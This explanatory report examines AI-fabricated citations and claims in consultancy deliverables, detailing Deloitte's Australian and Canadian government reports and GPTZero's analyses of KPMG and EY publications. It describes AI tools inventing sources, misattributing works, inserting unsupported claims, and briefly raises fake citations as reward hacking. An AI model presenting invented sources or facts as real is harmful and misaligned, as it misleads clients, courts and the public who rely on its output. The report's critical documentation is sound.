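# Fabricated AI outputs delivered to clients, and the excuse that the technology is to blame

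## What is a fabricated AI output, and how does it reach a client?

A fabricated output is content that an AI system presents as fact although no source or data supports it. It is usually called a hallucination, though some writers prefer "confabulation" because "hallucination" suggests a mind that perceives things. In this report, a client is anyone who receives the work and relies on it, such as a paying customer, a government that commissioned a study, a court, or the user of a company's chatbot. Since 2023, consultancies have delivered reports citing sources that do not exist, lawyers have filed invented judgments, and chatbots have described policies that their companies never adopted. A common defence is that language models always make some things up, so the organisation that used one is not to blame.

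Fabricated outputs are easiest to count in court cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on language models and missing legal authority, reports that one public tracker held 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations by October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. *MuninAI* (2026) cites an audit that estimated about 146,000 hallucinated citations in 2025 preprints and journal articles.

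To produce text, a language model calculates how likely each word or part of a word is to come next, given the words so far. It adds one to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from training on enormous quantities of writing. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), tells judges in England and Wales that public chatbots do not draw their answers from authoritative databases. The output is the combination of words the model predicts to be most likely, which is not necessarily the most accurate answer.

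An invented reference looks like a real one because the same process produces both. References follow rigid patterns (surname, year, title, journal, page range), and a model trained on millions of them can fill in each part plausibly. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) describes an invented reference that credited four authors with a paper on an "event spatio-temporal transformer" at a 2023 signal-processing conference. The vocabulary suits the field and the conference is real, but the paper does not exist. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) points out that a fabricated citation looks exactly as well supported as a real one to anyone who does not check it.

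### Four kinds of error

Imagine that a consultancy writes a report on rural bus subsidies for a transport ministry. The names, titles and figures below are imaginary.

| Error | Example in the report | What a checker would find |
|---|---|---|
| A source that does not exist | "K. Marsh, 'Rural Bus Fares and Job Search', *Journal of Regional Transport*, 2021" | No such article, in that journal or any other |
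| A real source with altered details | An article by P. Hughes from 2019, cited as "Hughes and Brandt, 2022" | The article exists, but Brandt did not write it and the year is wrong |
| A real source that does not say what the report claims | "Hughes (2019) found that free buses cut unemployment by a fifth" | The article is real and the reference is correct, but Hughes studied ticket prices and never measured unemployment |
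| A false figure or event | "In March 2024 the county withdrew 38 of its 112 routes" | The county withdrew none |

The Judiciary uses "hallucinate" for much the same range of errors: fictitious cases, citations and quotes, misleading statements of the law, and factual errors. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) use finer categories for American court filings. They add wrong page numbers and misquotations, since lawyers cite to the page and quote word for word. In one of their examples, the text gave a case called *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* the reference "995 F.2d 348", which is genuine but belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Someone who looked up the number alone would find a real judgment and might not check further.

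Ansari sorted 100 fabricated citations from papers accepted at the 2025 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference, by their most obvious fault. Sixty-six were complete inventions and 27 mixed real and false details. Four carried a working identifier that led to a different paper, two contained unfilled placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and one had a plausible title that matched nothing. The sample came from a company whose tool flags references it cannot match to a source, so it would have missed real papers cited for findings they do not contain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their measurements of ChatGPT models and call their rates a conservative lower bound. Most published counts of fabricated citations probably miss this kind, which is the third row of the table.

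The risk also depends on the tool. Some products run a search first and give the model real documents to work from. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from academic search tools of this type and found that the tools almost never invented a source. The remaining faults were small errors in bibliographic details and real papers that did not support the claim. A firm that switches from a plain chatbot to such a tool should therefore expect fewer invented articles, but their absence does not prove that the footnotes are sound.

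Two checks correspond to these errors. An existence check confirms that a cited source is real and correctly identified. A support check confirms that the source supports the claim it is cited for. In *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, written for university examiners, Ali and Elawady (2026) split the existence check into two steps. The examiner first finds any record of the work, then compares its authors, year, venue and page numbers with those in the reference. The second step is needed because, as *CiteAudit* (2026) notes, a reference with a wrong venue or identifier can look structurally complete and still be invalid. Ali and Elawady consider both steps easy enough to run on a whole bibliography. They would apply the support check to a sample, starting with the citations behind the central claims, because it requires reading and judging each cited passage.

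Neither check would catch the claim about withdrawn bus routes, because it cites no source. Someone has to check the number against the county's records.

### Real, flawed and hallucinated citations

People misspelt titles and got page numbers wrong long before language models existed, so a wrong reference does not by itself show that an AI invented anything. The best-known attempt to distinguish human errors from AI fabrications comes from GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations.

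Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, show how the company distinguishes real, flawed and hallucinated citations. Their example is "Deep learning", an article that Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton published in *Nature* in 2015. A real citation gives those details. A flawed one might shorten the first names and misprint the title as "Deep leaning", as a tired person might. The hallucinated version names a "Samuel LeCun Jackson" as author, moves the article to a journal called *Science & Nature* and dates it 2021. GPTZero calls the production of such references "vibe citing", a phrase it coined because "fake citations" seemed too morally charged. It applies the term to citations that probably came from generative AI, judging by fabricated authors, titles or identifiers, details merged from several real works, and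 paraphrased, padded or shortened titles or author lists. The definition excludes spelling mistakes, dead links and missing page numbers.

Naboulsi instead treats a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the reference still points to the same work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different real one. That test depends on which work the reference identifies, while GPTZero's depends on how the error probably arose, which is harder to establish from the page. Shmatko and Esau acknowledge in *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work* that a flag is evidence but cannot guarantee that AI produced the citation. Their software also labels a citation "fake" when either the authors or the title fail to match, even if a person could work out which document the writer meant.

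Much of the public record about consultancies depends on GPTZero's figures, and its individual entries deserve more trust than its headline totals. The company profits when fabricated citations look common, and its articles end by inviting readers to try the product. It advertises that the tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations, but in Shmatko and Esau's own test on 98 difficult citations, it found 94.2% of the fakes. However, GPTZero usually publishes each disputed reference beside the nearest real source, so anyone can repeat the lookup. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, on a KPMG report, also says the investigators used a stricter definition of "hallucination" than they apply to academic papers.

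### From commission to delivery

A deliverable is the finished work that an organisation hands over under its own name. Several people handle the bus report before it becomes a deliverable. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's guide to quality in official analysis, names four roles that fit most professional work: a commissioner who asks for the analysis, an analyst who does it, an assurer who checks it and an approver.

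When the ministry commissions the work, it agrees on the question, deadline and price with the consultancy. Nobody has fabricated anything at this stage, but this is the client's best chance to settle how much checking the work will get. The Government Analysis Function wants the specification to define the level of assurance the commissioner requires. A ministry could use the specification to ask for a copy of every cited source.

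A fabricated output can first enter the work during research. The analyst asks a chatbot for studies on bus fares and employment, and the Marsh article appears in the list between two real ones. Trying to open the article would reveal that it does not exist. If the analyst instead copies the list into a file of notes, a colleague who sees it next week cannot tell that a chatbot supplied the reference.

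Drafting is a second and perhaps worse route. An analyst writes a confident paragraph, then asks a model to add supporting references. Because the model has to find sources for a claim already made, it may cite real papers that don't support it. Ali and Elawady identify drafting literature reviews as the stage most susceptible to fabricated citations. Errors can also come from old text, such as the earlier reports that consultancies reuse. Ansari traced one false reference in a NeurIPS paper to a 2024 preprint and suggested that a model had absorbed it during training. But both papers present a method called NFL-BA, so the simpler explanation is that the authors reused their own earlier reference list.

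The draft then goes to review. *The AQuA Book* requires some formal assurance by a person independent of the analyst, and it distinguishes verification (is the work free of error and true to its specification?) from validation (is it fit for its purpose?). A reviewer who concentrates on validation can approve a clear, relevant, well-argued report whose footnotes cite sources that don't exist. GPTZero's investigators suspect that an AI referencing tool generated the citations in the KPMG report. If a firm runs such a tool after the review, it can add errors to references that were correct when the reviewer saw them, so the check that sources exist has to cover the version the client receives.

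At sign-off, a named person approves the deliverable and takes responsibility for it. In the consultancy, that person will usually be a partner, who is unlikely to open the sources cited in 140 footnotes but can refuse to sign without a record of who opened them. Similarly, the Judiciary holds judges personally responsible for material produced in their name, and lawyers responsible for whatever they put before the court.

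The client can still find the error after delivery, but only by doing work it paid someone else to do. Liu and colleagues observe that in litigation, the burden of checking falls on opposing lawyers, clerks and judges. If a report is published, its claims can also be repeated elsewhere. GPTZero found claims from the KPMG document in trade publications, a major Czech newspaper and the answers of other companies' chatbots.

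A customer-service chatbot has none of these stages between the model and the client. A passenger asks the bus company's chatbot whether a missed connection earns a refund, the model generates a policy, and the passenger reads it immediately. The company can limit the subjects the chatbot covers, make it quote approved text and test it beforehand, and can sample conversations afterwards. But nobody except the customer can check the answer as it is delivered, and customers are badly placed to do so. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (Gultekin-Várkonyi, 2026) describes chatbots that now give legal guidance directly to non-experts, and the Judiciary warns that people without lawyers rarely have the skills to verify what such systems tell them.

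### Blame, accountability and liability

When the ministry discovers that K. Marsh never wrote anything, it will want to know who is responsible, which can mean several things. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining blame through causation and fault, so a person is to blame for harm they caused by acting badly. The analyst who pasted in the reference without opening it is an obvious candidate, and so is a manager who cancelled the review to meet the deadline.

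Accountability is the duty to explain a failure, put it right and bear its consequences. Cooper and colleagues, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, say an actor is always accountable to a forum, meaning someone entitled to ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose sanctions. The actor need not have caused the harm. The partner who signed the bus report owes the ministry an explanation even without having used the chatbot, because signing was a promise to answer for the contents.

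Legal liability is narrower and less predictable. It depends on contracts, statutes, professional rules and the law of negligence, and it determines who must pay a refund, damages or a fine. A firm can be liable for an employee's mistake even if its directors did nothing wrong. It can also avoid liability for widely condemned conduct if its terms of business exclude the claim.

Excuses tend to blur these ideas, and did so even before language models existed. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, one of Cooper's co-authors, described four ways in which computers erode accountability. Two of them closely resemble the defence that the technology is to blame. Developers treat software errors as unavoidable "bugs", and people use the computer as a scapegoat, as if it were a moral agent. Even if errors of some kind are unavoidable, that mainly affects blame, and the partner still has a duty to explain why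 nobody looked for them.

Nissenbaum also wrote of "many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. With AI, the most important division is between the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it in its own work or service. For the bus report, the provider is the company that trained the model and the deployer is the consultancy. A software firm that built the model into a research tool may sit between them. The provider can influence how often its model fabricates and what warnings users see, but it doesn't know that a paragraph about bus fares is going to a ministry. The consultancy does, and it has the draft, the deadline and the footnotes in front of it. A company that trains its own model and offers it as a chatbot on its own website is both provider and deployer.

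## What happened when Deloitte delivered false references to two governments?

Deloitte is the largest of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms by revenue, and its national firms advise governments as well as companies. In 2025, outsiders found invented sources in two of its reports. One was a review of Australia's automated system for penalising welfare recipients. The other was a ten-year health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador. The Australian case is much better documented because two federal departments released their correspondence with Deloitte under freedom of information law.

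### The Australian review

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on income support who do not meet the conditions of their payments, usually by suspending those payments. An IT system automates much of this. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to check whether the system's code matched the law and the department's policies. Deloitte delivered a Statement of Assurance dated 18 June 2025 and a 237-page Final Report dated 4 July.

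The client department knew that Deloitte would use AI for part of the job. In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said it had sent the client a proposal covering the possible tools and their risks. The client then agreed to let Deloitte analyse the code with a tool chain built on ChatGPT, which the client licensed and ran in its own cloud account.

Officials also looked over the footnotes before accepting the work. On 1 July, one of them sent Deloitte a list of faults in the draft, according to a file from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). Three links led to missing pages, several others had a stray space in the address, and some page numbers needed fixing. Clicking links could not have exposed the invented books and articles, because those footnotes had no links.

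Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the published report and noticed a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public law at the same university. Rudge had never heard of the book and thought its title lay outside Crawford's field. Rudge told the Associated Press (2025) that it was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret". Rudge found up to 20 errors and alerted the media, and the *Australian Financial Review* published the story on 22 August.

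That was seven weeks after the date on the report, but the public may have had it for much less time. The Associated Press dates publication to July, but a notice on a tax policy blog, Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, puts the release after a Commonwealth Ombudsman's report from early August. If the blog's date is right, a specialist reader took about two weeks at most to find the errors.

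### The invented works and the false quotation

The newspaper first asked about four works. Two were books under Crawford's name, which Crawford had confirmed did not exist. The third was an article attributed to Carolyn Adams that nobody could find. The fourth had the right author, journal and issue for a real article by Terry Carney, but the wrong title.

Deloitte's first explanation made this sound like a copying error. In a draft press statement it showed the department at 4.24 that afternoon, Deloitte wrote that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". In a letter to the department that evening, it said the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list, and it attached corrections.

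Five days later the newspaper asked about a quotation in the body of the report. The quotation concerned a case that Deanna Amato had brought over "robodebt", an earlier automated scheme that wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients. Deloitte had quoted two sentences by "Justice Davis" on who must prove that a debt exists, citing paragraphs 25 and 26. The judge was Jennifer Davies, and her orders in the case don't contain those sentences or any paragraphs with those numbers. Deloitte had also given the case the reference number of an unrelated migration case. Rudge considered the quotation worse than the invented books because the report was effectively an audit of whether the department was obeying the law, and Deloitte had misstated the law to the government.

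Officials then checked the footnotes themselves, all 141 in the Final Report and 44 in the Statement of Assurance. They could not find at least a dozen of the cited works. Some of those works may exist, since the officials also found real sources cited with the wrong year, misspelt authors or the wrong parliamentary committee. Two web addresses ended in fragments of a site's name joined by plus signs and numbers, which look like they were left over from source labels copied from ChatGPT. These fragments suggest that somebody pasted in references from a chatbot with web search, but the chatbot may have either found those sources or only formatted them.

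One false reference also misdescribed how Deloitte had done the work. The June statement, *Independent Review of Targeted Compliance Framework*, listed a review of academic literature among the firm's methods. The footnote cited the non-existent Crawford book as an example of the literature reviewed.

### Which AI tool caused the errors?

Deloitte gave its fullest account in the letter to the Department of Finance, dated 2 September. Near the end of the project, its staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house chatbot, for what the firm called "publishing related tasks". They asked the tools to shorten a summary of the Amato case. They also entered their source list and draft citations, and asked for the citations to be completed in a particular style. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

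Asking the tool to complete the citations was riskier than asking it to format them. Formatting rearranges existing details, but completing a citation means filling gaps, which a model can do without having the facts. This easily explains the Carney reference, which kept most of its original details. It explains the Crawford book less convincingly. If the staff entered a full list of real sources, it is hard to see why the tool would have added a book that was not on the list and cited it at six different page ranges.

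Deloitte did not give the client this account in August. In its September letter, Deloitte claimed to have told the client the "nature and cause" of the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied on 8 September that nobody had mentioned generative AI as the cause. In her letter, published in a second file from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), she also wrote that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. Deloitte withdrew its "nature and cause" claim on 12 September, as HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reported once the letters became public.

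The revised report is dated 26 September and appeared on the department's website on 3 October, the Friday before a long weekend in much of Australia. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reports that Deloitte had deleted a dozen references to the two Crawford books and two to a non-existent paper by Björn Regnell, a Swedish professor. Deloitte had also removed the false quotation and rewritten the reference list. The methodology section now disclosed the use of a tool chain based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, running on the department's Microsoft Azure cloud account.

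Rudge called this a confession, and many news reports treated it as the explanation for the false references. However, the client had approved that tool chain for analysing code, and Deloitte's covering letter described the new passage as a record of "the agreed use" of the tool. Deloitte had told the Department of Finance that MyAssist and a separate use of ChatGPT were behind the errors, but the revised report mentioned neither. The public therefore learned about the authorised use of AI in October, but didn't learn about the unauthorised use until the letters came out.

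Rudge also argued that nobody could trust the recommendations, because an AI had done the core analysis. The letters indicate that the footnote errors Rudge found came from a different stage of the work, which makes them weaker evidence for that argument. The letters do not show whether the code analysis was sound.

### Did the claims ever rest on sources?

Rudge's more telling objection, quoted by HCAMag, was that Deloitte had not replaced each false reference with the corresponding real one. In the new version, Rudge said, "there's like five, six or seven or eight in their place".

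The corrections that Deloitte sent on 22 August pair each disputed reference with its replacement, which allows a partial test of whether software only garbled the references. If an analyst based a claim on an article and software then garbled the title, the firm would only need to restore the title. If the firm had to assemble several other works to support the same sentence, the sentence probably did not come from any particular source.

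| Work cited in the July report | Footnotes corrected | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State* | 6, citing various pages from 45 to 125 | One chapter that Crawford wrote with two colleagues, without page numbers |
| Crawford, *The Rule of Law and Administrative Discretion* | 1 | A whole book that Crawford co-edited, without page numbers |
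| Adams, "Choice, Responsibility and the Regulation of Behaviour" | 1 | An article by Adams about the Australian Information Commissioner's office, plus an article by two other authors |
| Carney, "Automating Compliance and Administrative Justice in Australia's Welfare State" | 3 | Carney's real article in the same issue of the same journal |

Only the Carney correction seems to fix a garbled title. The newspaper still questioned whether Carney's article supported the recommendation Deloitte had cited it for, which was about designing the system in modules. The newspaper's source said Carney was arguing against excessively restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic in nature" and that a modular system would leave more room for human judgement.

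The other three look like substitutions. Deloitte introduced the Adams article with "Cf", which lawyers use to invite comparison with a source that makes a different point. The department's staff had to guess which book Deloitte had meant by the second Crawford reference, which would not have happened if an analyst had used a real book. They guessed Crawford's 2017 book on the Australian constitution, but Deloitte offered an edited collection from 2020.

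Some of this may be innocent. Many of the disputed footnotes accompanied general statements about administrative law that any number of works could support, and a careful reviewer might add several to be safe. But in that case the original references were decorative, or "tokens of legitimacy," as Rudge told the Associated Press. Deloitte could answer the objection by producing the source list that it says its staff entered into the AI tool. The list would show whether the software corrupted genuine references or somebody found the real works after the newspaper called.

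### The refund and the Senate

In the letter of 8 September, Rishniw demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11 including tax, because the report had not met professional standards and Deloitte had not followed its policy on disclosing AI. The instalment was about 22% of the contract price, and nobody had calculated it from the extent of the errors or the cost of checking 185 footnotes. A department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had paid.

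Senators questioned officials about the affair at budget hearings in October. The Department of Finance revealed the size of the refund and admitted it had learned of the errors from the media, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Finance called Deloitte's conduct "troubling" but would not call it unethical. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, wanted Deloitte to refund the whole fee. Natalie James, the head of the employment department, said Deloitte should apologise, and the minister at the hearing agreed.

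Five days later Deloitte (2025) did so in a letter from its Australian chief executive, Joanne Gorton, who accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The letter is franker than the account of 2 September, in which staff had carried out the required review but missed some errors. An unnamed source had given Tadros and Karp another version, in which an internal investigation blamed human error and reached no conclusion about AI.

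The matter returned to the Senate on 3 December. An *Australian Financial Review* article, which Media Dragon reposted as *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), describes the consequences up to then. An unnamed source said the partner responsible was leaving the firm, and James believed Deloitte had disciplined staff. The Department of Finance had asked every federal agency that had hired Deloitte in the past year whether it had concerns about the firm's work. The department was also investigating whether Deloitte had broken the government's supplier code of conduct, and officials said a breach could lead them to seek more money.

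On 3 February 2026 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the September version of its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) with a third version. The department notes the change on the report's web page, explaining only that the update addressed "identified corrections". Deloitte had described the process behind the second version, released in September, as a comprehensive independent review under its chief risk officer, and had told officials that nobody used AI in it.

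### The health plan in Newfoundland and Labrador

The Canadian report was longer and cost more. Newfoundland and Labrador hired Deloitte in March 2023 under a contract worth C$1.1 million, according to the provincial government's *Health Human Resources Plan to Improve System Underway as Contract Awarded* (2023). *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) reported that the province eventually paid just under C$1.6 million in eight instalments. The 526-page report came out on 29 May 2025, with forecasts for 21 health occupations and more than 100 recommendations. Six weeks earlier, the province had issued a policy on the responsible use of AI that covered consultants and vendors as well as its own employees.

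Nobody reported a problem with the health plan for almost six months. In September Radio-Canada reported false citations in the Education Accord, a plan for schools that the province had also commissioned. In November The Independent, a local news outlet, published *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I*, which identified at least four citations in the health plan to papers that did not exist or that nobody could find. Deloitte had not disclosed any use of AI in the plan.

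The reporter, Justin Brake, had contacted the researchers named in the citations. Deloitte had credited Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, and several colleagues with a study of the cost-effectiveness of keeping nurses in rural posts. It used the study to argue that incentive payments save money, because recruiting and training replacements costs more. MacLeod replied that the team had never done such an analysis or had the financial data for one. Gail Tomblin Murphy, another nursing researcher, said a paper credited to her on the cost-effectiveness of local recruitment did not exist, and that she had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

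A third citation credited researchers with finding that respiratory therapists had suffered more stress during the pandemic. Its link led to an article on the journal's website about something else. The journal's owner later confirmed that it had never published the cited paper. A reviewer who only tested whether the link worked would have accepted this reference.

In one respect, these errors were more serious than most of the Australian ones. The false Australian works were largely legal commentary, and a reader could judge many of the arguments without them. Two of the Canadian citations were supposed to report measurements of what saves a health service money. If nobody made those measurements, the reader has no evidence for the result except Deloitte's word.

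Four days after the story, Deloitte Canada responded in a statement quoted in The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The firm denied using AI to write the plan but said it had "selectively used" AI to support a small number of citations. It accepted full responsibility for their accuracy, promised corrections and stood by its recommendations. The statement did not name the tool or explain what "support" meant, which could include asking a model for references to back up sentences staff had already written.

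The province told Deloitte to check every citation and report back. The premier, Tony Wakeham, called the mistakes unacceptable and said he would discuss with his staff whether to ask for a refund, according to paNOW. Deloitte would not say whether it would give one. The following August, *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* (Brake, 2026) recorded no repayment. By then the health department was also defending the plan, saying that its main long-term value lay in the forecasting model, which the false citations had not affected.

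Newfoundland and Labrador added provisions on AI risks to its contract templates ten days after the first story, and bidders must now declare whether they intend to use AI, as the Canadian Press reported in paNOW's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026).

Chris Bruce, a resident of the province, complained to its professional body for accountants, which opened an investigation but decided in May 2026 that it had no jurisdiction. The province's contract was with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company, while the firm registered with the regulator was Deloitte LLP. No member of the profession had worked on the plan. Bruce objected that the plan named its author only as "Deloitte" and did not indicate until the last page that the accounting firm had not produced it. Bruce believed the consultants had benefited from the reputation of accountants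 who are held to stricter rules.

### How the two cases compare

| | Australia | Newfoundland and Labrador |
|---|---|---|
| Price | About A$440,000 | Just under C$1.6 million |
| Who found the errors | Christopher Rudge, an academic reader | The Independent, a local news outlet |
| Time until the first story | 7 weeks from the date on the report, probably less from its release | Almost 6 months from release |
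| AI use disclosed beforehand | Code analysis, to the client but not in the report | None in the report |
| Money returned | A$97,587.11 | None announced |

In both cases, the people whose names Deloitte had misused proved that the references were false. Language models tend to attribute invented work to real specialists, since those names appear most often in writing on the subject. A real name makes a false reference more persuasive to a general reader, but much less persuasive to that specialist or a colleague. An invented government factsheet has no named author who could disown it, so the errors that became public in these two reports are likely to be the ones that were easiest to recognise.

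The two clients also dealt differently with the press. On 22 August, Deloitte asked the Australian department to approve its draft statement. An official refused within 15 minutes because the statement relied on Deloitte's own assurances. In Newfoundland and Labrador, the government sought Deloitte's approval for the government's own reply. Emails that Brake obtained show a communications officer listed Deloitte among those who had approved a draft reply to The Independent, then passed on the firm's request for "a small edit". The department says it consulted Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of the citation review. The health minister, Lela Evans, was uncomfortable with the draft and wrote her own reply.

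## What was wrong in the reports that EY, KPMG, PwC and Accenture published?

EY, KPMG and PwC are the other three Big Four firms, and Accenture is one of the largest technology consultancies. Between May and November 2026, GPTZero published evidence of false references and unsupported claims in documents from all four firms. No client had commissioned the documents, and most were "thought leadership", the industry's name for free reports that advertise a firm's expertise. The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026) describes PwC's reports as a way to win consulting work in the Middle East. KPMG issued its report in several local versions, which differed mainly in the foreword and the contact details on the back cover.

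The reports were free, so readers had no fee to recover, but they could still make expensive decisions based on them. A director thinking of buying AI agents (software that carries out tasks with little supervision) wants to know whether similar companies use them and what they gained. Companies seldom publish this in detail, and a firm that advises thousands of them seems well placed to know. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, warned that people and AI systems recycle such reports because they treat them as highly credible.

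### KPMG's 45 citations

KPMG International published its annual study of customer experience, *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, in October 2025. One chapter described how companies in different countries were using AI, and all 45 of the report's citations were for case studies in that chapter.

GPTZero tried to find the source behind each citation. It judged five accurate and found 12 too vague to trace. Another 28 seemed to match a real source but had altered or invented details. GPTZero classified 16 of these 28 as hallucinations and was unsure about the rest.

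In most of the 28, the title was a loose paraphrase. KPMG cited "AI Integration: Transforming Financial Journeys" and named the bank BNP Paribas as its author. The nearest match is an article about the bank, "BNP Paribas Accelerates AI Integration: What This Means in Practice". GPTZero argues that a person would not keep paraphrasing titles or mistaking an article's subject for its author, which is a good reason to suspect an AI referencing tool. But readers could easily take its statement that 40 of the 45 titles are "fake" to mean that 40 sources do not exist, and GPTZero did not find that.

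GPTZero also applied its categories inconsistently. It noted a wrong year or author in three of the five citations it labeled "accurate". It was unsure about an NHS citation with the wrong title and author, yet called others with the same two faults hallucinations. Another checker could reasonably categorize several citations differently.

GPTZero then compared the 33 traceable citations with the claims they accompanied. Twelve supported the claim, seven supported part of it and 14 did not support it. The counts below combine GPTZero's two sets of verdicts.

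| Verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Supports part of it | Does not support it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| Hallucination | 6 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Too vague to trace | – | – | – | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, but six of the 16 "hallucinations" did. Five citations are too few to conclude that accurate ones are less reliable, and one of the two that failed may have been attached to the wrong paragraph. Still, the counts show that checking whether a source exists and checking whether it supports the claim find different faults. KPMG's citation about the Swiss bank UBS gave the exact title of a real *FinTech Magazine* article, so it would have passed a quick lookup, but the article described no AI agents. In its citation about the carmaker Škoda, KPMG got the title and date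 wrong, but the source supported what it wrote about the company's voice assistant.

Some of the support verdicts are questionable too. GPTZero marked a Mercedes-Benz citation as partial support because a human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a poor source, but that reason concerns the source's quality rather than whether it supports the claim. GPTZero gave no reason for rejecting a citation about the German retailer Otto.

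In 12 of the 14 failures, the source did not mention AI agents. The agents in a Microsoft article about the Dutch telecoms company KPN were human employees. KPMG wrote that the East Japan Railway Company (JR East) was using AI agents to recommend journeys and predict disruption. The matching source, a 2019 press release about JR East joining a transport alliance, does not mention AI.

KPMG's case study of Verbund, an Austrian electricity company, mixed up two businesses. It described Verbund as using AI agents for real-time analysis. The cited press release announced that Verbund's investment arm was funding Qurrent, a Swedish start-up whose software manages energy for commercial and industrial sites. The release did not mention the agents, weather forecasts, smart appliances or electric vehicles that KPMG described.

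GPTZero suspects that somebody asked an AI research tool for examples of agentic AI, and that the tool inserted agents into stories that had none. That explanation fits the pattern well, but a copywriter trying to sell AI agents could have exaggerated in the same way.

The best evidence that KPMG's claims were false came from the organisations it had described, because a claim can be true even if its footnote doesn't support it. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*, writes that UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London all told the Financial Times that KPMG's accounts of their AI use were wrong. GPTZero had marked the citation for each of these case studies as not supporting the claim. These cases aren't a fair test of GPTZero's accuracy on the other citations, because the newspaper may have used GPTZero's list to choose whom to call.

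KPMG wrote that the NHS in Greater Manchester used AI agents for tasks including triaging patients and predicting hospital readmissions. Futurism's *Insulting Firm* suggests that the claim probably came from the press release cited in KPMG's footnote, which was about an AI tool for diagnosing lung cancer.

At least one false claim had no footnote. KPMG's report described "Sara" as an Emirates chatbot that could change passengers' flights. Sara is a robot assistant that the airline introduced in 2023, and it cannot change bookings. KPMG removed the report from its websites in June 2026, about eight months after publishing it.

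### EY and the missing McKinsey study

In late 2025, EY Canada published *Points of Attack*, a 44-page report on loyalty-scheme fraud, in which criminals steal customers' air miles or shopping points. EY credited the report to two partners and a senior manager. It had no footnotes. A table at the back listed titles and web addresses, but most of the addresses did not work.

GPTZero judged 16 of the 27 references to be hallucinations. Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* adds that GPTZero thought another four "may not exist online". The evidence for the 16 varies. For one article, supposedly from the technology site BleepingComputer, GPTZero had only a dead link, which doesn't meet its own definition of a hallucination, and it conceded that the site might have removed the page. The evidence was stronger for a supposed report by the research firm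 Gartner, because no Gartner publication matched the title. Deleted pages could explain one or two of these failures but are unlikely to explain so many in one table.

EY cited a "Loyalty Economics Report (2022)" by McKinsey, another consultancy, for the claim that customers worldwide held US$200 billion in unredeemed points. McKinsey published no such report. GPTZero found the same title cited in a post on Financial IT, a small British website, that had made almost the same claim six months earlier. EY, or a search tool it used, had apparently copied an invented reference from someone else. A firm could therefore publish a fabricated source even if its own AI tool had invented nothing. Looking for the report on McKinsey's website would have exposed the problem either way.

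EY's figures also contradicted one another. In the executive summary, US$200 billion was the value of all loyalty points, 30% to 50% of which went unused, but on page 10 it was the value of the unused points alone. If the page 10 figure and the percentages were both right, all loyalty points would be worth between US$400 billion and about US$670 billion. EY cited a different invented source for each version, attributing one to *Forbes* and the other to McKinsey.

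Other statistics came from real sources but appeared without their context. EY wrote on page 6 that fraud attacks on loyalty schemes had risen 89% since 2019, and on page 11 that they had risen 89% between 2018 and 2019. The source partly supported the second version. EY also wrote that 72% of loyalty programmes had reported theft or fraud, but attributed the figure to a payment company on one page and a fraud-prevention company on another. The figure seems to have come from a 2017 Ipsos survey, which would make it about eight years old when EY used it.

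ACS's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors* reports that EY withdrew the document after GPTZero's investigation. Some clients may already have heard its figures in person, since National Technology News' *EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found* says EY's Canadian consultants used it.

### PwC's government customers

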